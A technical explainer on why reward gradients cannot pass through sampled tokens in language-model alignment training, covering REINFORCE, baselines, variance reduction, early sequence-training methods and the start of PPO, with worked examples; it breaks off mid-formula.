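# How the Non-Differentiability of Sampled Text Shaped Alignment Training

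## Why a reward gradient stops at sampled text

Alignment training adjusts an already capable language model so that its responses fit what people want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, they optimise the language model to produce responses that score well.

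Training a language model on a reward poses a difficulty that its earlier training does not. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the final score would change if each parameter changed slightly. A language model produces text by randomly sampling one discrete token at a time, and gradients cannot be calculated back through those samples. Much of the technical variety in alignment training comes from different ways of handling this problem.

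### How a language model produces text

The unit of text is the token, a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. When OpenAI researchers first applied RLHF to a large language model, in work that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe, the model was a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt, such a network computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities that are all positive and sum to one:

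$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

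Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already drawn. In reinforcement learning, or machine learning by trial and error, $\pi_\theta$ is called the policy, which is the model in training viewed as a probability distribution over responses. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it only appends that token to the state. The reward is zero until the end-of-sequence token, when the finished response receives its score. Lambert points out that many RLHF implementations treat the entire response as one action. The choice makes no difference here, because in both descriptions the only randomness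 is in sampling the tokens, and the score comes after the last token is sampled.

### Backpropagation, and why ordinary training is unaffected

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, mostly multiplications, additions and a few fixed nonlinear functions. Backpropagation starts from the number at the end of the chain, usually a loss that training should lower, and works backwards, multiplying at each operation by the rate at which that operation's output changes with its input. One backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, and an optimiser then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. However, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) note in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that backpropagation suffices only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters.

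Pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, meets the condition. As Wolfe, in *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, explains, the next token is already present in the data. The network reads a passage and outputs a probability distribution at every position, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows:

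$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The token $x_t$ enters this formula only as an index that selects a probability, so computing the loss requires no sampling. At each position, the derivative of the loss is $p_i - 1$ with respect to the correct token's logit and $p_i$ with respect to every other logit, so every logit receives a signal. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to example responses for the model to imitate, so it doesn't require sampling either.

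The network itself is differentiable throughout. A problem arises only when the training signal depends on text the model has just generated.

### The objective that needs samples

RLHF has exactly that dependence. Ziegler and colleagues wanted their model to earn a high reward without drifting far from the model they started with, and in slightly modernised notation their objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

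The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses from the policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, weighted by $\beta$. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability a frozen reference model gives it. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for several purposes, including keeping the policy in the region where the reward model's scores could be trusted. In their style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent, since the human judges were rating only style. Lambert reports that many later recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty. Omitting it does not remove the difficulty with gradients, which comes from the first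 term.

The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the responses come from the current policy, so each update to the parameters changes the distribution from which the next responses come. Training on these responses is called on-policy, while training on responses collected beforehand is called offline. Lambert observes that work on preference tuning often uses "on-policy" a little more loosely, to include responses from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

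Like rollouts, the samples that people label can come from the current policy or from an earlier model. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model that they kept retraining on fresh samples with one that saw only samples from the original model. In both cases, the policy learned from its own new rollouts. On one summarisation dataset, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time. On the style tasks, the two policies did about equally well.

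### The step where the gradient is lost

A computer can sample a token by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose segment contains $u$.

If the logits change slightly while $u$ stays fixed, the boundaries between segments also shift slightly. Almost always, $u$ still lies in the same segment, so the token, the rest of the response and the reward stay the same, and the derivative is zero. Occasionally a boundary crosses $u$. The token then switches to a different one, the continuation may change, and the reward jumps, so there is no derivative at that point. Backpropagation needs a derivative at every step of the computation, but at the sampling step the derivative is either zero or undefined.

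*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the argument with a coin that returns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If $p$ increases by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the result of a flip stays the same with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and changes from 0 to 1 with probability $\varepsilon$. The derivative of an individual flip is therefore 0 with probability 1. But the mean of the flips is $p$, whose derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. Averaging the derivatives of individual flips gives 0 instead of 1 because it misses the rare jumps that change the mean.

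Randomness alone does not block a gradient. Arya and colleagues contrast the coin with a draw from an exponential distribution of scale $p$, which a program can compute as $-p \log(1 - u)$. For a fixed $u$, this number changes smoothly with $p$, so one can differentiate through the draw. Gradients that differentiate the reward through the generated output in this way are called pathwise gradients.

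The same division appears in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library. Its manual page *Probability distributions* (2017) lists a differentiable sampling function, `rsample`, for the normal distribution and other continuous ones. The categorical distribution, from which a language model draws tokens, has only the plain `sample`.

### A policy that writes one word

A toy case makes the numbers visible, and later sections return to it. Suppose a policy writes a single token, either "yes" or "no". It has one parameter $\theta$, and the probability of "yes" is

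$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

Let $\theta$ be about $-1.386$, so that $p = 0.2$. The reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and there is no KL penalty. The expected reward is $J = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$, and the slope of the sigmoid gives the exact gradient:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p) = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$$

We can also estimate this gradient from samples. Suppose we draw 10,000 tokens, using a random number for each, then raise $\theta$ by 0.01 and draw again with the same random numbers. The probability of "yes" rises from 0.2 to about 0.2016, so on average 16 of the 10,000 tokens switch from "no" to "yes". The average reward rises by 0.0016, and dividing by the change of 0.01 gives 0.16, the correct value. But an automatic differentiation program computes the effect of an infinitesimal change on each draw separately, so it returns 0 for all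 10,000 draws.

If "yes" had appeared in a training document, the loss would have been $-\log p$, with derivative $-(1-p) = -0.8$. That one example would have given a clear push towards "yes" without any sampling.

### The average is smooth, but nobody can add it up

The toy case also shows that a common way of describing the obstacle is slightly wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write of the KL-penalised objective that, because language is discrete, "this objective is not differentiable". Taken literally this cannot be right. For a given prompt, the expected reward is a weighted sum over all possible responses:

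$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Each weight is a product of softmax probabilities, which vary smoothly with the parameters, and the rewards are fixed numbers. If response length is limited, the sum is finite, so it has a gradient, $\sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Schulman and colleagues state that, in general, the probabilities must depend continuously on the parameters, but the samples may be discrete and the reward may be discontinuous. The reward of a single sampled response, however, has no useful derivative. The wording in *Direct Preference Optimization* is harmless shorthand among specialists, but it suggests that the gradient does not exist, when the practical problem is obtaining it.

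The sum has two terms for the one-word policy, but for a real model it has far too many to compute. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a response of 100 positions give $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ possible responses. Even the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, in which GPT-2 continued a passage for only 24 tokens, allow about $10^{113}$ continuations, far more than the estimated $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Any workable method has to rely on a tiny sample of the possible responses.

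Measuring the slope directly, by sampling some responses, nudging a parameter, sampling again and comparing the average rewards, gives a noisy estimate when the nudge is small. Arya and colleagues show that if the two sets of samples are independent, the variance of the estimate grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ as the nudge $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the toy case, with a nudge of 0.01, comparing one draw before with one draw after can only give $-100$, 0 or 100. The standard deviation is about 57, while the true slope is 0.16. Each measurement also covers only one parameter, so the 774 million parameters in the GPT-2 version that Ziegler and colleagues trained would each need their own nudge.

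### Two obstacles that are easy to confuse

So far the reward has been a number with no specified source. The source matters because people often confuse the problem of the discrete draw with a separate one, that the reward may be a black box.

Wolfe's introduction to the subject illustrates the mix-up by saying that one cannot backpropagate because the score comes from a human annotator, whom nobody can differentiate. That is true of human raters, and many automatic checks are not differentiable either. *NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward for programming tasks that is 1 if the generated code passes its unit tests and 0 if it fails, so the test suite provides no gradient to follow. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists the black-box cost function as a separate difficulty from an expectation that cannot be computed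 in closed form.

In standard RLHF, however, the policy learns from a reward model rather than directly from the human, and the reward model is a differentiable neural network. Developers typically build one by taking a language model and adding a final layer that outputs a single number, the score. The reward model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, and backpropagation can handle every later operation. One can therefore compute how the score would change if the embeddings moved a little, and *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) relies on this. But the paper calls direct application to tokens infeasible, and it optimises in a continuous space, converting the result to text only at the end.

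A learned reward model therefore replaces the black-box reward with a differentiable one, but sampling a token is still a discrete step. The gradient passes from the score back through the reward model to the sampled token's embedding and stops there, because small changes in the policy's logits do not change the token. The gradient at the embedding is also hard to use directly, because it points towards a slightly different vector, and in general no token in the vocabulary has that vector as its embedding.

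The gradient also stops at sampled text in diffusion language models, which predict all positions in parallel and refine the text over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. In *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025), the scorer was a small neural network, Qwen3-0.6B, but the sampling step still broke the chain of differentiable operations between the logits and the score.

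The reward can be a black box even when the model's output is continuous. An image generator outputs continuous pixel values, for example, but human raters or some other opaque scorer may judge its images. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) separates methods that only query a reward for its value from those that backpropagate through it, and places reinforcement learning on continuous diffusion models with non-differentiable rewards in the first group.

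Distinguishing black-box rewards from discrete sampling affects what one can blame on sampled text. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues already had a differentiable reward model, initialised from the same language model they were training, but they still optimised the policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the reward's value and not its gradient. Since the reward was not a black box, discrete sampling can explain that choice, although this doesn't prove it was their reason. Lu and colleagues do give that reason. They write that one cannot differentiate the reward through the sampled tokens because generated text is discrete, and "therefore" they use a policy-gradient method. However, their rewards for code come from unit tests, which are not differentiable either, so a differentiable way of sampling tokens would not have been enough.

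Researchers have found four ways around the discrete sampling step. They can estimate the gradient of the average reward from scored samples, as REINFORCE and PPO do. They can replace the step during training with a smooth approximation, such as Gumbel-Softmax, and differentiate through that. They can treat sampled responses as fixed data, for instance by keeping the best ones and training on them as if a person had written them. Or they can avoid sampling during training, as direct preference optimization does by learning from pairs of responses for which human preferences have already been recorded.

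## REINFORCE: estimating the gradient from scored samples

The oldest way around the sampling step avoids differentiating any single response. It rewrites the gradient of the expected reward as an average that a program can estimate from some responses and their scores. Mohamed and colleagues trace the idea to the 1960s, when several groups developed it independently, one of them to design stable nuclear reactors. In machine learning it is usually called REINFORCE, the name that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave to a family of learning rules for networks with random units. Its other name, the score-function estimator, comes from statistics, where the "score" is the gradient of a log-probability and is unrelated to the reward.

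### The derivation

For one prompt $x$ and fixed rewards, the gradient of the expected reward is the sum given earlier:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Sampling cannot estimate this sum yet. To estimate a sum by sampling, one needs each term to carry the probability of drawing it, and the factors $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ are not probabilities. Some are negative, and together they add up to zero. The rule for differentiating a logarithm supplies what is missing:

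$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Substituting this into the sum puts the probability back in front of each term, which makes the sum an expectation:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

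A program can now draw $N$ responses from the policy, score them and average:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r(x, y^{(n)})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{(n)} \mid x)$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true gradient. That holds even when $N$ is 1.

Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum with one term per token. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes the sampled word as a surrogate target. The update is the one that ordinary training would make if that word were the correct answer, multiplied by the reward. REINFORCE therefore amounts to fine-tuning a model on its own responses, where better responses count for more and a negative score reverses the update.

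The code is short. In Lambert's version, the program adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, multiplies the total by a number derived from the reward, flips the sign and backpropagates. Backpropagation does not have to pass through the sampling step, because it starts from the log-probabilities of tokens already drawn and treats the reward as a constant.

### What the estimator needs, and what a pathwise gradient needs

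The derivation never differentiates the reward, so the reward can be a unit test that returns 0 or 1, a human rating, or the output of a closed program. Mohamed and colleagues also list simulators and graphics engines. REINFORCE therefore removes two obstacles, the discrete draw and the black-box reward, and one cannot tell from a team's use of it which of the two the team was trying to avoid.

REINFORCE requires a policy that one can sample from, and one must be able to compute and differentiate the log-probability of each sample. A less obvious condition is that changing the parameters must not make previously impossible outcomes possible. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate this with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. The mean is $\theta/2$, so its true derivative is $1/2$, but the estimator gives $-1/2$ on average. The error arises because increasing $\theta$ extends the interval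 to values that could not be sampled before. Language models meet the condition because the softmax gives every token a positive probability.

Unlike REINFORCE, a pathwise gradient requires both the reward and the function that turns random noise into a sample to be differentiable, but it doesn't require the probability of the sample. Each sample then provides information about how the reward would change in every direction, whereas REINFORCE gets one number. Mohamed and colleagues report a bound on the variance of pathwise gradients that depends on how steeply the reward can change and not on the number of dimensions. But in their experiments with sharply peaked or rapidly oscillating functions, the pathwise estimate was sometimes noisier than the REINFORCE estimate. Pathwise gradients can also explode in long computations.

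Extending pathwise gradients to discrete outputs such as tokens runs into a problem that Williams identified in 1992. Backpropagating through a random draw works for a normal distribution, where the output is the mean plus the standard deviation times standard noise. But for a unit that outputs 0 or 1, Williams found that the average slope of a nonlinear reward need not have any particular relation to the slope of the average reward. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves more generally that, for common discrete distributions, no weighting of the reward's slope at the sampled points gives the exact gradient for every differentiable reward.

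For example, let $y$ be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be $3y^2 - 2y^3$. The reward is 0 at $y = 0$ and 1 at $y = 1$, so the expected reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. But the reward's slope is 0 at both values of $y$ that the program can sample. A constant reward has the same slopes, yet the derivative of its expected value is 0, so the slopes alone cannot determine the derivative. Methods for discrete variables must therefore compare reward values, as REINFORCE does, or accept some bias.

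### The noise in the one-word policy

The estimator's weakness is its high variance, which the policy that writes "yes" with probability 0.2 illustrates. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1 - p = 0.8$ for "yes" and $-p = -0.2$ for "no". With a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", a single sample gives an estimate of 0.8 if it is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The mean of this estimate is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, which matches the exact gradient from before, but its standard deviation is 0.32, twice the gradient itself.

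Adding 10 to both rewards changes neither the difference between them nor the gradient, but the estimates become $11 \times 0.8 = 8.8$ for "yes" and $10 \times (-0.2) = -2$ for "no". Four times out of five, the policy writes "no" and the update makes that word more likely because its reward is positive. The rarer but larger updates towards "yes" correct this error on average.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward before multiplying. The table shows the result for four cases. Its last column is the number of draws needed to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

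| Rewards for "yes" and "no" | Baseline | Estimate for "yes" | Estimate for "no" | Mean | Standard deviation | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 400 |
| 11 and 10 | none | 8.8 | −2 | 0.16 | 4.32 | 72,900 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 225 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |

Even the second row compares well with nudging $\theta$ by 0.01 and measuring the change in reward between independent draws. That method would need about 12.5 million pairs to reach the same precision.

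The baseline of 0.2 is the policy's average reward, which is the natural choice. The best baseline is 0.8, because a draw of "yes" moves $\theta$ four times as far as a draw of "no", so errors on "yes" matter more. For rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is $0.4 \times |b - 0.8|$, so any baseline above 1.6 gives a higher standard deviation than no baseline. The standard deviation is zero in the last row only because this example has two outcomes and one parameter. In a real network, each parameter would have its own best baseline, and developers generally use an estimate of the average reward instead.

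This kind of noise can slow learning and can also make a policy settle on the wrong action. Williams describes a two-action learner without a baseline that always converges to a single action and has a nonzero chance of converging to the worse one, even though its average update is always in the right direction. Once the policy puts all its probability on one action, it no longer samples the other, so it cannot correct the error.

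### Why a baseline adds no bias

The means in the table agree for a general reason. Subtracting $b$ from the reward changes the expected estimate by $b$ times the expected score, and the expected score is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

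Probabilities sum to one, so any parameter change that raises some probabilities lowers others by the same total. The proof takes the baseline $b$ outside the sum, which is valid only if $b$ does not depend on the response being scored. It may depend on the prompt and the current parameters. If each token has its own baseline, the one for token $t$ may also depend on the tokens before it.

The KL penalty contains $\log \pi_\theta$, so it changes with the parameters, while the derivation treated the reward as fixed. Differentiating the penalty directly adds only a term proportional to the expected score, which is zero by the same identity. A program can therefore subtract $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each response's reward and treat the result as a constant when differentiating. Lambert describes traditional policy-gradient methods as working this way.

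A good baseline should be close to the average reward for the particular prompt, since some prompts are much easier than others. Developers can train another network to predict it, or they can draw several responses to the same prompt and let them serve as one another's baseline. With $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$, the leave-one-out baseline for response $k$ is the mean reward of the others:

$$b_k = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \neq k} r(x, y_i), \qquad A_k = r(x, y_k) - b_k$$

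The difference $A_k$ is the advantage, the amount by which the response's reward exceeds its baseline. Suppose the one-word policy produces "yes" once and "no" three times. The baseline for "yes" is 0, so its advantage is 1. The baseline for each "no" is $1/3$, the average of the other three rewards, so its advantage is $-1/3$.

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that reward. Lambert shows that subtracting the plain mean of all $K$ rewards instead gives the same advantages multiplied by $(K-1)/K$, so a program that uses the plain mean takes slightly smaller steps, but still in the right direction on average.

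The larger drawback is that every prompt now needs several responses, and some groups contain no information. If all $K$ responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. With four draws from the one-word policy, this happens about 41% of the time, nearly always because all four words are "no".

### Rare rewards and long responses

When rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, reaching the 10% precision in the table takes $100(1-p)/p$ draws, which is 400 at a success rate of 0.2 and 99,900 at one in a thousand. Lambert notes that sparse rewards raise the variance because scores of 0 and 1 lie further apart than closely clustered ones. As successes get rarer, the absolute spread of the estimates shrinks, but the gradient shrinks faster, so the relative error grows. Without a baseline, failures contribute nothing to the estimate, so a model that solves one problem in a thousand must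 write about a thousand solutions before it gets anything to learn from.

Length does its damage in a different way. Let the policy write $T$ words instead of one, each independently "yes" with probability 0.2 and all governed by the same $\theta$, and let the reward depend only on the first. The true gradient is still 0.16. But the estimator multiplies the reward by the summed scores of all $T$ words, so a response that begins with "yes" reinforces whatever happened to follow. Those accidental pushes cancel on average, and each one adds variance:

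$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = 0.1024 + 0.032\,(T-1)$$

At 100 words the standard deviation is 1.81, and the number of draws needed rises from 400 to about 12,800. Mohamed and colleagues find that the variance grows faster, on the order of $D^2$, when the reward is itself a sum of $D$ terms.

Subtracting the average reward of 0.2 barely helps here, reducing the 12,800 draws to about 10,100. The estimator has no information about which word earned the reward, and a baseline only corrects for rewards that are too high or too low overall. This credit-assignment problem is severe for language models, whose responses often run to hundreds of tokens and receive one score at the end. In Lambert's account, leave-one-out and similar methods give every token in a response the same advantage. When a mathematical solution has one wrong step near the end, training therefore discourages all the correct steps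 along with the mistake.

The remedy in principle is a value function, which predicts the expected final reward from any unfinished response. A token's advantage is then the change in that prediction when the token arrives:

$$A_t = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

In the 100-word example, the value starts at 0.2, changes to 1 or 0 after the first word, and then stays there. The first word gets an advantage of 0.8 or $-0.2$, and the other 99 get zero. The standard deviation returns to 0.24, regardless of length. This calculation assumes a perfect value function. In practice, developers have to train another network to approximate it, and its errors may bias the gradient if they enter it.

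### Perturbing the weights instead of the words

Evolution strategies are another family of methods that need only scores, but they randomize the model's weights instead of the tokens. The program adds random noise to the whole parameter vector, runs the altered model and records its reward. It then shifts the original parameters towards the perturbations that scored well.

This too is a score-function estimator. Williams gives the score for the mean $\mu$ of a normal distribution as $(y - \mu)/\sigma^2$. If one treats the model's weights as the draw $y$ and the current parameters $\theta$ as the mean, the estimate becomes

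$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\, \epsilon_n, \qquad \epsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $r_n$ is the reward of the model with weights $\theta + \sigma \epsilon_n$. Strictly, this is the gradient of the average reward over a cloud of nearby models, a slightly smoothed version of the original objective.

The method requires no backpropagation, so any hardware that can run the model can also train it. One perturbation covers a whole response, so noise builds up across the weights rather than from token to token. Each weight receives its own random push, and their effects cannot be separated using a single reward. Even with only one weight, as in the one-word policy, a single draw with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a standard deviation of about 4.5, compared with 0.32 for REINFORCE. Scoring each perturbed model on many prompts removes part of that noise but requires generating more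 text.

### Training text generators before large pretrained models

Williams worked with small networks in which every unit received the same reward. In theory, the average update followed the gradient for any valid baseline, but this didn't establish which baseline to choose. In experiments, baselines that tracked recent rewards greatly sped up convergence and sometimes changed the outcome. Learning was especially slow in the version closest to text generation, where one reward came after a sequence of steps. Williams attributed this to spreading credit or blame uniformly over all the steps.

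By 2015, recurrent networks were generating translations, headlines and image captions. Researchers trained them to predict the next word of a human reference text, but evaluated them with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping word sequences between the output and the reference. Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook argued that a model trained only on human text never learns to recover from its own mistakes, a problem they called exposure bias. They also objected that the metrics are not differentiable, so researchers could not train on them directly. REINFORCE addressed both problems because it trains on the model's own output and works with any score.

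However, REINFORCE failed when applied to an untrained network. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a random policy almost never produces anything that gets a useful score, and Ranzato and colleagues never got training to converge in a reasonable time. Their solution, MIXER, began with ordinary next-word training. It then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence, keeping the ordinary loss for the rest, and moved the boundary back in stages until REINFORCE covered the whole sentence. They drew only one sample per sentence and reduced variance with a linear predictor of the reward, which took the network's internal state at each word as input.

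Compared with next-word training, MIXER raised the ROUGE score for summaries from 13.0 to 16.2 and the BLEU score for German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7. The gain for captions was smaller, from 27.8 to 29.2. Ranzato and colleagues also tried a differentiable alternative, which fed the network a weighted blend of its top few predicted words so that backpropagation could pass through. It did no better than next-word training on translation and worse on the other two tasks. They concluded that optimising the final metric beats making the discrete decisions differentiable, but the two methods also differed in their training objective, because the blended model was still trained on the next-word loss rather than the metric.

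In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) reduced the variance more directly. They trained a second network, the critic, to predict the final score that would follow from each possible next word. At each position, the update averaged over the entire vocabulary using the critic's predictions, whereas REINFORCE uses only the sampled word and the score that followed. This lowers the variance but introduces bias, because the critic's predictions are never exact. To make prediction easier, they gave the critic the reference translation as input, which isn't possible when training a model on questions that have no reference answer.

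The critic sometimes gave very high values to words that the model almost never produced, and training could diverge until Bahdanau and colleagues penalised such predictions. They also needed a second copy of the critic to supply its training targets, and the method did not work unless this copy was updated slowly.

In their results on a small German–English dataset, lower variance did not always bring a higher score. When the model picked the most likely word at each step, next-word training scored 19.3 BLEU, REINFORCE with a linear baseline 20.9, and the full actor-critic method 21.7. REINFORCE with the critic used only as a baseline, which left the gradient unbiased, scored highest at 22.2. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that noise had helped by keeping the model from memorising the 153,000 training pairs. On an English–French dataset with more than 12 million examples, the order of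 the top two reversed. Actor-critic scored 30.9 and REINFORCE with the critic as baseline 29.8, both combined with next-word training, which scored 29.3 alone.

Image captioning produced a much cheaper baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, had their model write two captions for each image, one by sampling and one by always taking the likeliest word. The score of the second served as the baseline for the first:

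$$A = r(y_{\text{sampled}}) - r(y_{\text{greedy}})$$

Training raised a sampled caption's probability only if it scored higher than the caption the model would have produced in actual use. This required generating one more caption, but not training another network. On the public leaderboard for the MSCOCO captioning task, an ensemble of four such models raised the best score on CIDEr, another overlap metric, from 104.9 to 114.7.

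Rennie and colleagues compared baselines over four random seeds. The model had a CIDEr score of about 98 after next-word training. REINFORCE raised it to 110.4 with no baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the self-critical one. So most of the gain was possible without variance reduction, provided that training began from a competent model. The self-critical baseline generally gave less noisy gradients than the learned one, except in the first epoch, when its gradients were much noisier because most sampled captions scored far below the greedy one. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) later reduced the variance further by changing only the baseline.

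The choice of score also mattered more because models could now be trained on any score. When Rennie and colleagues trained a simpler captioning model on a different metric, METEOR, its METEOR score rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but its CIDEr score fell from 90.9 to 80.5.

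## PPO and the simpler policy-gradient methods that followed

The captioning work showed that REINFORCE can improve a competent text generator if it has a sensible baseline that is easy to compute. But when OpenAI researchers began training large language models on human preferences in 2019, they used a more elaborate policy-gradient method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). OpenAI had published it in 2017, and Lambert counts OpenAI Five, which mastered the video game Dota 2, among PPO's successes. Like REINFORCE, PPO estimates the gradient from scored samples, but it adds techniques for reducing the noise and for making several updates from each batch. Since 2024, researchers have removed much of what PPO added and then had to fix some of what they kept.

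### One round of PPO

In each round, the policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the program stores the probability that the policy gave to every token. The reward model scores the finished responses, and a frozen reference model supplies the probabilities needed for the KL penalty. PPO usually applies this penalty to each token. Each token therefore has its own small reward, $r_t$, which can be negative, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score.

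The program then has to decide which tokens deserve the credit. For this it approximates the value function with a value network, typically another language model whose output layer gives a single number, the predicted remaining reward. The network's prediction error at token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

where $V$ is zero once the response has ended. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from token $t$ onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

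$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

$\lambda$, which ranges from 0 to 1, controls how much the program relies on the value network. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is the change in the network's prediction when the token is added, which has little noise but includes the network's errors. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward received from that token onwards minus the prediction made just before it. This is REINFORCE with a learned baseline, which is unbiased but noisier.

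Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1 and there is no KL penalty. The value network predicts 0.2 at the start, 0.6 after the first token and 0.5 after the second, so the errors are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantages equal these errors, and training discourages the second token. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantages are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, and training encourages all three tokens. A common setting for language models is $\lambda = 0.95$, which gives about 0.76, 0.38 and 0.5. But even this setting depends heavily on the value network in a long response, because the final token's error has a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier.

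Generating text is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After one step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and the REINFORCE formula requires samples from the current policy. PPO corrects for the difference by weighting each token by a probability ratio:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the updated policy is twice as likely to write a token, that sample counts twice. This technique is known as importance sampling. Ratios far from 1 can produce destructively large updates, so PPO limits their effect by clipping:

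$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t A_t,\; \bar\rho_t A_t)\big]$$

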